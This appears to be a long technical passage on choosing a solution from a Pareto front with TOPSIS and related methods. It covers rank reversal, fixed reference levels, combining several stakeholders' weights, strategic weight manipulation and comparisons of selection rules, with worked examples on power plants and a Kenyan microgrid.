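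Pooling several runs with different seeds and removing the dominated solutions gives a better approximation of the front, but the scale still depends on whichever extreme solution the runs find.

### Adjusting the weights

The simplest repair is to change the weights whenever the ranges change. If $R_i$ is the old range of criterion $i$ and $R_i'$ is the new one, the new weights should satisfy

$$w_i' \propto w_i \, \frac{R_i'}{R_i}$$

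When Z joins the list, the equal weights become 85.4% on cost and 14.6% on emissions. This keeps the company's previous scale, and C returns to first place with 0.928. Stakeholders have to make the same adjustment themselves in swing weighting, but here it is calculated, so nobody has to remember it. The ideal and nadir points still move, so the ranking can still reverse, as in the compromise plant example.

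### Fixing the scale and the reference points

To rule out reversals completely, the analyst can choose a best level $g_i^{\text{best}}$ and a worst level $g_i^{\text{worst}}$ for each criterion and keep them whatever is on the list:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - g_i^{\text{worst}}}{g_i^{\text{best}} - g_i^{\text{worst}}}, \qquad v_i^+ = w_i, \qquad v_i^- = 0$$

Each solution's score now depends only on its own values. Shih and colleagues conclude that only fixed ideal and nadir points rule out rank reversal entirely. The normalisation has to be fixed too, because under vector normalisation a second copy of A would still change the divisors.

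Costa and colleagues describe four earlier versions of this approach, which differ mainly in where the fixed levels come from. Chen, Kilgour and Hipel (2011) let the decision maker set them, perhaps from business benchmarks, and normalise the distances from those levels instead of the raw values. Kong (2011) also sets both points from the decision maker's preferences and uses range normalisation between them.

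García-Cascales and Lamata (2012) get a similar effect by adding two fictitious alternatives, one with the best conceivable value of every criterion and one with the worst. They divide each column by its largest value, which the fictitious rows keep constant. The analyst then runs TOPSIS as usual and leaves the two extra rows out of the ranking. Shih and colleagues suggest adding only the best row, but the nadir would then still depend on the real solutions, so the worst row is also needed.

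De Farias Aires and Ferreira (2019) call their version R-TOPSIS, for robust TOPSIS. Anagnostopoulou, Sotiropoulos and Tserpes (2024), in *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts*, set out its steps. Each criterion gets a domain from $d_{1i}$ to $d_{2i}$, and the analyst normalises in one of two ways:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{d_{2i}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - d_{1i}}{d_{2i} - d_{1i}}$$

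The first formula puts the ends of the weighted scale at $w_i d_{1i}/d_{2i}$ and $w_i$, and the second puts them at 0 and $w_i$. If high values are better, the upper end is the ideal and the lower end is the nadir. For a criterion such as cost, they swap. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues print the first pair of ends for both formulas, which would be wrong for the second unless $d_{1i}$ is zero. They use the method to rank nine designs for an aircraft fuselage panel on ten criteria. The ranking is the same as with ordinary TOPSIS, except that the sixth and seventh places swap. Since they didn't add or remove any designs, the example gives little evidence about rank reversal.

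### What fixed levels require

Someone has to know sensible limits for every criterion before seeing the front. Setting them generously to be safe can change which solution comes first. Suppose the company allows costs from €90 million to €170 million and emissions from 0 to 60,000 tonnes. With equal weights and the second R-TOPSIS formula, E comes first with 0.789 and D second with 0.783, whether or not Z is on the list, but the company started with C. The generous limits stretch the cost scale much as Z did, and imply a price of €1,333 a tonne in a weighted sum.

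Costa and colleagues give a similar warning about a grading scale that formally runs from 0 to 100. If the actual marks lie between 15 and 40, and 35 counts as high, the formal limits compress the marks into a narrow range, as an outlier would. Fixed levels therefore need to be chosen with the same thought as swing weights.

Tight limits have a different drawback, which is that a new solution may fall outside them. If the company fixes the scale at the original ranges, €100 million to €110 million and 10,000 to 50,000 tonnes, Z scores 0.460, not far below A's 0.500. That score is far too high for a plant that costs €50 million more than the upper limit. Like design H, which scored too high when the nadir came from the front alone, Z is far from the nadir but on its worse side. The analyst can exclude such a solution or widen the limits, but widening them changes the scale again and can bring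 back rank reversal.

Other methods were designed to use fixed levels. Shih and colleagues mention SPOTIS, which uses user-defined ideal and anti-ideal points, and COMET, which ranks options through fuzzy rules about a set of reference cases. COMET needs experts to judge those cases, and the number of cases can grow rapidly with the number of criteria.

### Veto and desired levels

TOPSIS-RAD, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2026, deals with solutions outside the limits by giving the two ends different meanings. For each criterion the decision maker states a veto level $v_i$, beyond which a solution is unacceptable, and a desired level $d_i$, beyond which further improvement earns nothing. The method then works as follows:

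1. Remove every solution that is worse than the veto level on any criterion.
2. Replace any value better than the desired level with the desired level itself.
3. Normalise the resulting values $\tilde f_i(x)$ between the two levels:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{\tilde f_i(x) - v_i}{d_i - v_i}$$

4. Multiply by the weights and calculate the TOPSIS score, with the ideal at $w_i$ and the nadir at 0.

The paper's equations set the ideal at 0 for criteria on which low values are better, although its normalisation gives the desired level a value of 1. Anyone programming the method should use $w_i$ as the ideal for every criterion, or a plant's low cost will reduce its score.

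Suppose the board vetoes costs above €118 million and emissions above 44,000 tonnes, and desires €102 million and 12,000 tonnes. The veto removes A and Z. With equal weights, D scores 0.823, C 0.785, E 0.691 and B 0.579, and Z can't affect these scores. The ranges between the desired and veto levels are €16 million and 32,000 tonnes, so equal weights in a weighted sum imply €500 a tonne, the price the board gave in the swing-weighting example. If the board had chosen its levels without considering that price, the same calculation could have recommended a different solution.

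In Costa and colleagues' example, the ranking depends heavily on the veto and desired levels. The seventh alternative ranks first when the veto is 20 and the desired level is the highest observed value of each criterion. The fourth ranks first when the veto is the lowest observed value of each criterion and the desired level is 80 throughout. If the desired level stays at 80 but the veto moves to 20, the fifth alternative drops from second place to ninth, the last place among those that pass the veto. They call this intended behaviour, since the user has stated different requirements. That explanation is reasonable if the requirements are real, as with a legal limit on emissions, but less convincing if the user made up round numbers only to fill in a required field.

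They also wrongly suggest that desired levels well above every observed value bring back ordinary TOPSIS. The desired levels still set the scale, so raising one brings the solutions' scores on that criterion closer together, until the criterion hardly affects the ranking.

However, capping can give a dominated solution the same score as the one that dominates it. A plant at €110 million and 11,000 tonnes is worse than E, which costs the same and emits 10,000 tonnes, but they score the same because both are below the desired 12,000 tonnes. The analyst should remove dominated solutions first, as with ordinary TOPSIS, or use the uncapped values to break ties.

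### When the set ought to matter

Some decision theorists don't regard rank reversal as a defect. As Mazurek and Calvo summarise the debate over the analytic hierarchy process, Saaty and Vargas argued that a new alternative can legitimately change the context of a decision. Dyer replied that many reversals violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the preference between two options should not depend on a third. Mazurek and Calvo themselves say that reversal alone doesn't prove a method is flawed, and that users need to know which reversals are artefacts.

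The case for letting other options affect the choice is strongest when they compete with the chosen one. A manufacturer choosing which phone to launch may care about its price relative to the phones already on sale. If a much more expensive rival appears, a phone that used to look expensive becomes mid-priced, and customers may treat it differently. The rival phones therefore affect the outcome of the choice. The unchosen designs on a Pareto front usually don't, because once the company builds C, C doesn't have to compete with D or Z. Comparisons could still matter if a regulator ranked the company's plant against those of other firms, but the relevant alternatives would then be the other firms' plants, not the company's rejected designs.

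The set can also show the board what is attainable. Before the search, the board may not know whether emissions can be cut to 5,000 tonnes. If it finds that even €160 million only cuts them to 9,000, it learns that E is already close to the limit of what the technology can do. It might reasonably become more willing to pay for E, or give up on a target it had hoped to reach.

But TOPSIS moves its recommendation towards cleaner plants only when the extra reduction becomes more expensive. If Z cost €115 million instead of €160 million, the board would still learn that 9,000 tonnes is attainable, and at a much lower cost, yet C would stay first. A board that has learned something from Z can change its weights or its desired levels and explain why.

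## Whether one set of weights can stand for several stakeholders

TOPSIS takes one set of weights, but stakeholders usually weight the criteria differently. Suppose the company's finance director puts 0.8 of the weight on cost and 0.2 on emissions, while its head of environment does the reverse. With range normalisation, TOPSIS ranks plant B first under the finance director's weights and plant D first under the head of environment's. Averaging the two sets gives 0.5 on each criterion, and TOPSIS then ranks plant C first, although it is third under each person's own weights.

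### Averaging weights, scores or distances

Averaging the weights and running TOPSIS once is the simplest approach. An analyst can also run TOPSIS separately for each person and average the scores or add up the ranks. *An extension of TOPSIS for group decision making* (2007), by Shih, Shyur and Lee, combines the group's views inside the procedure. The analyst calculates each person's distances to the ideal and the nadir, averages each kind of distance across the group, and works out one score from the two averages. Here are the results for the five designs:

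| Design | Director's score | Head of environment's score | Average score | Score from average distances | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 7 |
| B | 0.826 | 0.390 | 0.608 | 0.611 | 5 |
| C | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 6 |
| D | 0.433 | 0.834 | 0.634 | 0.636 | 5 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 7 |

C wins on average scores and average distances, but B and D tie for first on ranks. Ranks ignore the size of the differences, so they don't reflect that C is tolerable to both people. Average scores do reflect this, but averaging them assumes that a 0.1 difference in score matters as much to the director as to the head of environment. C also wins if the analyst picks the design whose lower score is highest.

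Averaging weights also requires deciding whom to count. Including two more managers who share the director's weights raises the average weight on cost to 0.65, and B then ranks first. Averaging hides disagreement too, since two people who both want equal weights produce the same 0.5 as this divided pair.

### Can the average overrule everyone?

When there are two criteria, TOPSIS with averaged weights can't select a plant that every member of the group ranks below the same other plant. If it could, the group would have good reason to complain.

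Take two designs with range-normalised values $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(y_1, y_2)$, where $x$ is cheaper and $y$ is cleaner, so $x_1 > y_1$ and $x_2 < y_2$. Let $k = w_1/w_2$ be the odds on cost. $x$ scores higher than $y$ when $D^-(x)^2 D^+(y)^2 - D^+(x)^2 D^-(y)^2$ is positive. Dividing this by $w_2^4$ gives $ak^4 + bk^2 + c$, with

$$a = x_1^2(1-y_1)^2 - y_1^2(1-x_1)^2 > 0, \qquad c = x_2^2(1-y_2)^2 - y_2^2(1-x_2)^2 < 0$$

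A quadratic in $k^2$ with these signs crosses zero at exactly one positive value, whatever the value of $b$. So $x$ ranks above $y$ exactly when the weight on cost exceeds a certain threshold. If every stakeholder ranks $x$ above $y$, all their weights exceed that threshold, and so does their average. If one design dominates the other, their order is the same at every weight. The result also holds for vector normalisation, which only multiplies the odds by a constant.

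With three criteria, the guarantee fails. Suppose the director puts 0.6 on cost, 0.1 on emissions and 0.3 on noise, while the head of environment puts 0.1 on cost, 0.6 on emissions and 0.3 on noise. They choose from this front:

| Plant | Cost (million euros) | Emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Noise (decibels) | Director's score | Head of environment's score | Score, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
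| Cheapest | 100 | 50 | 60 | 0.655 | 0.130 | 0.432 |
| Cleanest | 110 | 10 | 60 | 0.130 | 0.655 | 0.432 |
| Quietest | 110 | 50 | 40 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.377 |
| J | 102 | 18 | 54 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.636 |
| L | 104 | 26 | 42 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.667 |

J comes first under both people's weights, but the averaged weights select L.

The reversal happens because TOPSIS squares the weights. For each person, the squared weights on cost and emissions add up to 0.37. The averaged weights are 0.35 on each, and their squares add up to 0.245. The squared weight on noise stays at 0.09, so noise gains influence even though neither person gave it more weight. Ranking by straight-line distance to the ideal also switches from J to L, for the same reason.

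A weighted sum avoids this because averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. With TOPSIS, the analyst can average the stakeholders' scores instead of their weights, since a plant that everyone scores higher must have the higher average. That seems a better default for three or more criteria.

### Reporting how often each design wins

An analyst doesn't have to settle on one set of weights. For the five designs, the company could publish the range of cost weights for which each one ranks first. Everyone could then see that only B, C and D rank first at weights between those the director and the head of environment prefer.

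With many criteria, such ranges are hard to list. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, estimates them by sampling. The computer draws thousands of random sets of weights, ranks the solutions under each, and records three things:

- The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which a solution takes a given rank.
- The central weight vector is the average of the weights that put a solution first. It describes the sort of person who would choose it.
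- The confidence factor is the probability that the solution ranks first under its own central weights. It matters when the measurements themselves are uncertain.

With two criteria, we can calculate the results exactly:

| Design | First, any cost weight from 0 to 1 | Central weight on cost | Average rank | First, cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 0.93 | 3.63 | 0% |
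| B | 23% | 0.75 | 2.73 | 28% |
| C | 24% | 0.51 | 2.36 | 39% |
| D | 26% | 0.26 | 2.65 | 32% |
| E | 13% | 0.06 | 3.62 | 0% |

If every weight is equally likely, D ranks first most often, but C has the best average rank because it never falls below third. If the analyst samples only weights between those of the two stakeholders, C ranks first most often. Under vector normalisation, E would rank first for 67% of all weights.

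These percentages describe sets of weights, not shares of people. Here, nobody in the company has stated a weight of 0.5, but the sampling treats it as at least as likely as the two weights that people did state. SMAA is more useful for finding which solutions have no support, and what someone would have to believe to choose each of the others.

### Adding fairness between groups

Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, modify SMAA for cases where the ranked items belong to groups. Their method, SMAA-Fair, gives more influence to draws that treat the groups evenly. One of their measures is statistical parity, the difference between the share of each group that reaches the top places. If $SP_l$ is that difference in draw $l$, the draw gets the weight

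$$f_l = \max_m |SP_m| - |SP_l|$$

The least fair draw therefore counts for nothing.

A synthetic test of SMAA-Fair used 100 candidates in two equal groups, with one group's scores on the third criterion raised by 0.15 and the other's lowered by 0.15. For the candidate who ranked first, SMAA-Fair reduced the central weight on that criterion from 0.177 to between 0.131 and 0.156, depending on the fairness measure.

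Pelegrina and Pelissari also ranked 179 countries on forest area, carbon dioxide emissions per person, life expectancy and income, and treated the 144 emerging and developing economies as the protected group. After the adjustment with statistical parity and average ranks, Sweden stayed first, Micronesia rose from eleventh to second, and Finland fell from second to fifth. Protected countries make up 80.5% of the list. Their share of the top 20 after the adjustment is 80% to 85% in one passage of the paper and 75% to 80% in another, and both ranges are close to parity.

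They concede that the final ranking can put a dominated item above the one that dominates it, and defend this as a necessary trade-off for fairness. But average ranks can't produce this reversal if every draw respects dominance, because the dominating item ranks higher in each draw. The problem arises only with their other summary, which assigns items to places to maximise the average acceptability of the assignments.

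SMAA-Fair doesn't resolve the dispute between the director and the head of environment. It is designed for fairness among the alternatives being ranked, such as countries or job applicants, whereas this dispute is between the people who set the weights. It also favours some weights because of the rankings they produce, so a stakeholder could reasonably object that the analyst has discounted her view.

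### Exaggerating a weight

If the analyst averages the weights, a stakeholder may get a better result by exaggerating hers. In the original pair, neither the director nor the head of environment can gain this way. The average weight on cost is 0.6 if the director claims 1.0 and 0.4 if the head of environment claims 0, and C wins in both cases.

But suppose the head of environment's weight on cost is 0.3. The average of the two true weights is then 0.55, which selects C. If the director knows this, she can claim a weight of 1.0, which raises the average to 0.65 and selects B. Under her true weights, her score rises from 0.700 to 0.826, while the head of environment's falls from 0.700 to 0.444. If he expects this and claims 0, the average is 0.5 and C is selected again. The company then gets the same plant as if both had been honest, but neither person's stated weight shows their true priorities.

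Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, study how far one person can change a ranking by choosing the weights. They define a solution's ranking range as its best and worst rank over all possible weights, and calculate it with an optimisation program. In one example with three solutions and four criteria, each solution comes first under some set of weights. They prove that, under a weighted sum, a solution can reach any rank it holds on a single criterion. Anyone with full control of the weights can therefore put an extreme point first by giving all the weight to the criterion on which it is best.

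In their simulations, ordered weighted averaging is harder to manipulate than a weighted sum. It applies the first weight to a solution's best value, the second to its second-best value, and so on, regardless of which criteria those values belong to. This is a serious drawback for stakeholders, who can no longer give cost more weight than emissions. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an alternative that is best on one of four criteria ranks last under every ordered weighting. Among the five plants, B could never rank first alone, because D's best value equals B's and D's other value is higher.

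*Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) extends the analysis to a group whose weights are averaged. The manipulator can persuade others to change their weights, at a cost for each unit of change, and the program finds the lowest-cost way to get a desired ranking. In the original dispute, a director who wanted B would have to claim 1.0 herself and persuade the head of environment to move from 0.20 to 0.26. Stakeholders may also state an interval instead of a number, and any change within the interval has no cost. If the head of environment had said "between 0.2 and 0.3", the director could have moved him to 0.26 at no cost. Both papers rely on worked examples and simulations, which show what manipulators could do but little about how often people try it.

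### Rules that reward honesty

With two criteria, using the median weight is a good defence against exaggeration. Suppose a plant manager who puts a weight of 0.6 on cost joins the director, whose weight is 0.8, and the head of environment, whose weight is 0.3. If all three state their weights honestly, the average is 0.57, which selects C. If the director claims 1.0, the average rises to 0.63, just enough to select B. The median is 0.6 in both cases, so it still selects C.

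The proof for two criteria shows why this works in general. If someone's true weight is above the median, reporting a different weight can only leave the median unchanged or lower it, further from her own. Since each pair of designs changes order only once as the weight varies, lowering the median can never select a design that she ranks higher. This assumes that TOPSIS, run with her true weights, ranks the designs as she would.

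With three or more criteria, the medians may not add up to 1. Research on dividing public budgets faces the same problem, because each voter proposes shares that must sum to the whole budget. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) solves it with moving phantom mechanisms. For $n$ people, such a mechanism adds $n+1$ artificial values, the phantoms, to the proposals for each item and takes the median. It then shifts all the phantoms at once until the medians add up to the full budget. The paper proves that nobody can bring the result closer to her ideal division, measured by the sum of absolute differences, by misreporting it. It also proves that if a voter raises her share for one item and lowers the others, the group's share for that item doesn't fall. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) studies which of these mechanisms stay close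 to the average of the proposals. It calls a mechanism proportional if its result equals that average whenever each voter wants to spend the whole budget on a single item.

An analyst could use such a mechanism to combine weights, but the proof doesn't fully carry over to TOPSIS. Voters in the budget model care about the division itself, whereas the company's stakeholders care about which plant gets built, and weights closer to a person's own can select a plant she likes less. In the example with noise, the averaged weights differ from the director's by a total of 0.5, and the head of environment's weights differ from them by 1.0. Yet the director prefers J, which the head of environment's weights select, to L, which the averaged weights select.

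### Is setting the weights a form of participation?

In their insurance study, Boonen and colleagues write that letting regulators, insurers and actuaries set the weights formalises "a participatory governance mechanism" within the algorithm. They didn't test this in their experiment, since they chose the weights themselves and describe no consultation.

They also made choices that stakeholders could not undo by changing the weights. For example, they left the most accurate model, which uses gender, out of the combination they optimised because it would be hard to defend legally. That is a sensible reason, but it meant that a stakeholder who put all the weight on accuracy still couldn't have got that model. Their list of participants also omits policyholders, although the price changes affect them directly. On the larger dataset, the fairness adjustments made young women pay more than their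 predicted cost and young men less.

The analyst's choices can put any of four of the five plants first, even with the same two stakeholders and the same stated weights. With the averaged weights of 0.5, range normalisation selects C, vector normalisation selects E, and adding the very expensive plant Z to the list makes D the winner. If the analyst adds up the two stakeholders' ranks instead of averaging their weights, B ties for first.

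The analyst also decides whether higher or lower values of each objective count as better. Timp and colleagues point out that stakeholders may disagree about this. For instance, a construction firm might welcome an expensive plant. If the optimiser minimises cost, it discards expensive plants that are no better on anything else, and no later choice of weights can bring them back. Timp and colleagues avoid this by using each stakeholder's preferences during the search, but someone still has to decide how much weight each stakeholder gets.

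Stakeholders have some power if they understand the scale and the weights determine which of several plants is chosen. They would have considerably more if they also agreed on the criteria, the normalisation and the aggregation method before seeing the ranking. Otherwise, they mostly just supply numbers for a formula that someone else controls.

### Losses that some people won't trade

Averaging can also offend people who don't think money can make up for certain harms. Karczmarczyk, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strong Sustainability Paradigm in TOPSIS Method* that TOPSIS fits "weak sustainability", the view that other kinds of capital can replace natural capital. Under "strong sustainability", other capital can't make up for some ecological losses.

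Their variant, STOPSIS, reduces the credit an option gets for doing very well on one criterion. If a value is better than the criterion's average, the analyst moves it towards the average by a chosen fraction $s$, then runs ordinary TOPSIS. (For criteria on which low values are better, the printed formula moves the bad values instead, but the discussion of the results makes clear that the good values should move.) They compare seven planned wind farms off the Polish coast on 30 equally weighted criteria. Ordinary TOPSIS ranks the Baltica 2 project first with a score of 0.611, just ahead of Baltic Power with 0.599. At $s = 0.5$, Baltic Power leads by 0.658 to 0.621, and at $s = 1$, Baltica 2 falls to fifth.

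This penalises lopsided solutions, but it doesn't enforce any stakeholder's limits. Among the five plants, only C is better than average on both cost and emissions. At $s = 1$, C therefore ties for the best adjusted value on both criteria and gets the maximum score of 1 whatever the weights, so neither the director nor the head of environment has any influence. C still wins with emissions of 22,000 tonnes a year, even if local residents consider anything above 20,000 unacceptable.

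A constraint protects the residents' limit directly. Capping emissions at 20,000 tonnes removes A, B and C before scoring, much as the veto levels in TOPSIS-RAD would. With equal weights on the original scale, D then scores 0.618 and E scores 0.500, so the company pays €3 million more than it would have for C. D and E tie if the analyst recalculates the ranges using only those two plants, so D's lead depends on keeping the original scale.

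Constraints can also conflict. If the director won't accept a cost above €105 million and the residents insist on their cap, no plant on the list qualifies. The stakeholders then have to negotiate or look for new designs, which is more honest than relying on a score that obscures their disagreement.

Stakeholders can exaggerate vetoes too, and vetoes are more powerful than weights. In the original dispute, the head of environment couldn't get D by claiming any weight, but he could get it by declaring a limit of 20,000 tonnes. A group that allows vetoes therefore needs a way to check them, such as asking for a legal limit, a safety standard or evidence of harm at that level.

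## How often the selection rule changes the answer in practice

Different selection rules often give different answers for the same list of solutions, and changing the weights or the normalisation can matter as much as changing the rule. The published comparisons are small, and many come from one group of chemical engineers. In an early comparison, *Application and Analysis of Methods for Selecting an Optimal Solution*, Wang and Rangaiah (2017) tested ten rules on mathematical problems and engineering applications and recommended three, including TOPSIS.

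Other researchers now rely on that recommendation. *A Multi-Objective Capacity-Constrained Optimization of Corn Planting Scheduling* (Cui, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tunes a genetic algorithm at length to schedule the planting of 2,569 seed populations, then picks the final schedule with TOPSIS, citing Wang and Rangaiah for that choice.

### Five rules on four lists

Wang and colleagues applied five selection rules to four lists of options, using two sets of weights for each list. Two of the lists are computed Pareto fronts. One has 16 designs for a fruit supply chain, which trade cost against responsiveness, a measure of how well the chain meets demand. The other has 74 designs for recovering solvent vapours, compared on five criteria. The remaining two lists contain machine tools and machining processes.

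The four rules they compared with TOPSIS work as follows:

- PROBID, which members of the same group proposed in 2021, also uses vector normalisation. It measures distances to a whole series of reference points, made up of the best values on the list, the second-best values and so on down to the worst. It then adds a bonus for distance from the average solution, in whatever direction.
- SAW is a weighted sum. It divides each value by the largest or, if low values are better, divides the smallest value by each solution's own.
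- MABAC compares each solution's weighted, range-normalised values with a "border" calculated from the whole list. The border is the same for every solution, so MABAC ranks them exactly as a weighted sum of range-normalised values does.
- Grey relational analysis (GRA), in the version they use, takes no weights. It adds up $1/(2-u_i)$ over the criteria, where $u_i$ is the range-normalised value.

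The published results give these counts:

| Rule | Same choice as TOPSIS, all eight cases | Same choice, four cases on computed fronts |
|---|---|---|
| PROBID | 6 | 3 |
| SAW | 3 | 2 |
| MABAC | 3 | 1 |
| GRA | 2 | 0 |

All five rules agreed in only one case, where the winning machine tool was the cheapest on the list and had almost the highest spindle speed. Changing the weights changed the TOPSIS choice on all four lists.

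A trivial difference adds as much to these counts as a large one. On the solvent front, with one set of weights, TOPSIS picks a design with a net present worth of 3.56 million and SAW picks one worth 3.53 million. Few managers would care which of those two they got. A manager would certainly care about getting the GRA choice instead, which is worth 5.70 million but has about 24 times the TOPSIS design's potential to form smog.

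### How much of the disagreement is normalisation

Wang and colleagues print the whole Pareto front for their fruit supply chain, so anyone can rerun TOPSIS on it. The next table shows the results with their two sets of weights and with equal weights. Vector normalisation reproduces their published choices.

| Stated weight on cost | Effective weight, vector normalisation | Choice, vector normalisation | Choice, range normalisation |
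|---|---|---|---|
| 0.886 | 95% | Cost 5.27 million, responsiveness 0.745 | Cost 5.36 million, responsiveness 0.777 |
| 0.500 | 72% | Cost 5.36 million, responsiveness 0.777 | Cost 5.71 million, responsiveness 0.799 |
| 0.125 | 27% | Cost 5.94 million, responsiveness 0.812 | Cost 6.76 million, responsiveness 0.823 |

The normalisation changes the choice in every row. In the last row, TOPSIS with range normalisation picks the same design as MABAC, so the published disagreement between the two rules comes from their normalisation. In the first row, TOPSIS and MABAC agree in the published results but disagree once both use range normalisation. Comparing the rules under their usual normalisations can therefore overstate or understate how much they differ.

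The weight of 0.886 on cost comes from the entropy method, which gives more weight to criteria that vary more. Vector normalisation then increases the influence of the same criteria, raising the effective weight on cost to 95%. Wang and colleagues suggest that users try several rules with entropy weights and with weights from CRITIC, a method based on the spread of the criteria and their correlations. They recommend these two methods because neither needs user input, but this also means that neither reflects a stakeholder's preferences.

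### Changing the data and running the rules again

Nabavi, Wang and Rangaiah (2024), in *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications*, tested stability instead of agreement. They took six lists of 6 to 120 alternatives, two of them computed fronts, and applied eight rules with three ways of calculating weights from the data. They then altered each list, recalculated the weights and checked whether the top choice changed. Eight rules on six lists give 48 chances for each entry:

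| Alteration | Changes with entropy weights | Changes with CRITIC weights | Changes with standard-deviation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the values of some criteria and add 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Replace some criteria by their reciprocals | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Remove about 10% of the alternatives | 3 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper prints a total of 26 for CRITIC weights, but the three entries add up to 22.)

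Reciprocals changed the top choice in 24% of all cases, and removals changed it in 7%. An earlier study by the same authors, *Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods for Engineering Applications* (2023), covered 16 applications with eight rules and two weighting methods. Reciprocals had the largest effect in that study too.

Nabavi and colleagues argue that a ranking shouldn't change when an analyst restates a criterion as its reciprocal, for example by minimising a forklift's lifting time per metre instead of maximising its lifting speed. The five plant designs show why the ranking does change. If they all produce the same output, the company could measure output per tonne of emissions instead of tonnes emitted a year. With range normalisation and equal weights, TOPSIS then ranks D (0.520) above C (0.508). Cutting emissions from 14,000 to 10,000 tonnes covers 10% of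 the range in tonnes, but 36% of the range in output per tonne.

The company has to decide which version reflects what it values, and a rule that gives the same ranking for both makes that decision in advance. SAW does this because it already takes the reciprocal of any criterion on which low values are better. Its normalised values are therefore identical in both versions, and only the recalculated weights can change its ranking. Nabavi and colleagues count SAW among the less sensitive rules, but its stability here comes from its formula and is not evidence that it chooses well.

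The removal test is probably too easy to pass, because Nabavi and colleagues removed alternatives at random, only once for each list. This often leaves in place the best and worst values that set the scale under range normalisation. For example, if six different alternatives in a list of 120 hold the best and worst values of three criteria, removing 12 at random leaves all six in place about 52% of the time.

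They also report rank correlations, which average above 0.98 after removals. These correlations barely reflect a change in the top choice when the list is long. Swapping first and second place lowers the correlation to 0.964 with seven alternatives, but only to 0.99999 with 120.

### A microgrid in Kenya

*Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded hybrid microgrids* (Nair, 2026) gives the most detailed example. A microgrid is a small local electricity system, and this one would serve Timbila, a Kenyan community not connected to the national grid. The designs combine solar panels, wind turbines, a battery and a diesel generator. Nair computes one front of 200 designs with a 16-kilowatt generator and another with a 7-kilowatt generator, then applies range normalisation and several selection rules to both.

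The criteria on the first front are cost, emissions, the share of energy dumped because nobody can use or store it, and the share from non-renewable sources. The second front replaces the non-renewable share with unserved demand. The cost-priority weighting multiplies the weight on cost by four. The sustainability weighting multiplies the weights on emissions and the non-renewable share by 2.5, and the reliability weighting triples the weight on unserved demand.

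| Generator | Rule | Solar modules | Battery (kWh) | Cost (dollars per kWh) | Emissions (kg a year) | Energy dumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kW | Nearest to the ideal | 278 | 328 | 0.217 | 2,508 | 6.6% |
| 16 kW | TOPSIS, equal weights | 288 | 400 | 0.223 | 1,675 | 7.3% |
| 16 kW | TOPSIS, cost priority | 284 | 284 | 0.195 | 2,236 | 8.4% |
| 16 kW | TOPSIS, sustainability priority | 303 | 400 | 0.220 | 927 | 10.0% |
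| 16 kW | Lowest cost on the front | 306 | 256 | 0.186 | 1,375 | 10.1% |
| 7 kW | Nearest to the ideal | 267 | 222 | 0.177 | 3,185 | 6.6% |
| 7 kW | TOPSIS, equal weights | 283 | 400 | 0.212 | 1,648 | 6.5% |
| 7 kW | TOPSIS, cost priority | 279 | 284 | 0.186 | 2,123 | 7.5% |
| 7 kW | TOPSIS, reliability priority | 290 | 400 | 0.211 | 1,281 | 7.7% |

TOPSIS at equal weights uses the same normalisation as choosing the design nearest to the ideal, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the nadir. On the first front, adding the distance from the nadir raises the cost by 3% and cuts emissions by a third. On the second, it raises the cost by 20%, which a village paying for its own electricity would notice. It also nearly halves emissions, reduces the share of demand left unserved from 0.54% to 0.29%, and requires a battery 80% larger.

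Changing the weights moves the choice by a similar amount. On the first front, going from equal weights to cost priority lowers the cost by 13% and raises emissions by a third. Yet the cost-priority choice is strange for someone who cares mainly about cost, because the cheapest design on the front costs 5% less and emits 39% less. The cheapest design's only disadvantage is that it dumps 10.1% of its energy instead of 8.4%, and a planner who compared the two might well choose it. TOPSIS probably ranks it lower because both designs fall further short of the ideal on dumped energy than on anything else, and squaring gives large shortfalls extra influence.

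Nair also tries the knee point, where a small gain on one criterion requires a large loss on another. On the first front, this rule leads to a design that dumps almost nothing but costs $0.401 per kilowatt-hour and emits 16,602 kilograms a year. Nair says a designer who doesn't value dump reduction highly wouldn't choose it.

Some of these results depend on how Nair set up the problem. Emissions and the non-renewable share are almost perfectly correlated on the first front, since the diesel generator causes both. In TOPSIS, two identical criteria with equal weights act like one criterion with $\sqrt{2}$ times the weight, so equal weights favour cleaner designs. The search also limited battery size to 400 kilowatt-hours, and 79 of the 200 designs on the first front are at that limit. With a higher limit, the equal-weight choice could be different.

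The search also missed a good design. A separate optimisation of an equally weighted sum found one with 288 modules and a 239-kilowatt-hour battery that costs 0.184 dollars, less than any design on the first front. Nair added it to the candidates by hand. The preference-guided search of Timp and colleagues is meant to prevent such gaps.

Changing the criteria had a larger effect than changing the rule. Nair simulated the 16-kilowatt candidates over 500 artificial years of weather and demand, then used TOPSIS to rank them on average cost, average cost in the worst 5% of years, average emissions and the probability of any unserved demand. None of the earlier rules had selected the top-ranked design, which has 378 solar modules and a 228-kilowatt-hour battery. Compared with the weighted-sum design, its average cost is 2% higher, but its average cost in the worst 5% of years is 10% lower and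 its average emissions are 84% lower. The weighted-sum design ranked 87th out of 201.

Nair also used the weighted-sum optimisation to size the generator. With equal weights, the resulting design had no generator and left 11% of demand unserved. Nair concludes that reliability needs an explicit limit. With unserved demand capped at 1%, the best design has a 3.9-kilowatt generator and costs 0.163 dollars.

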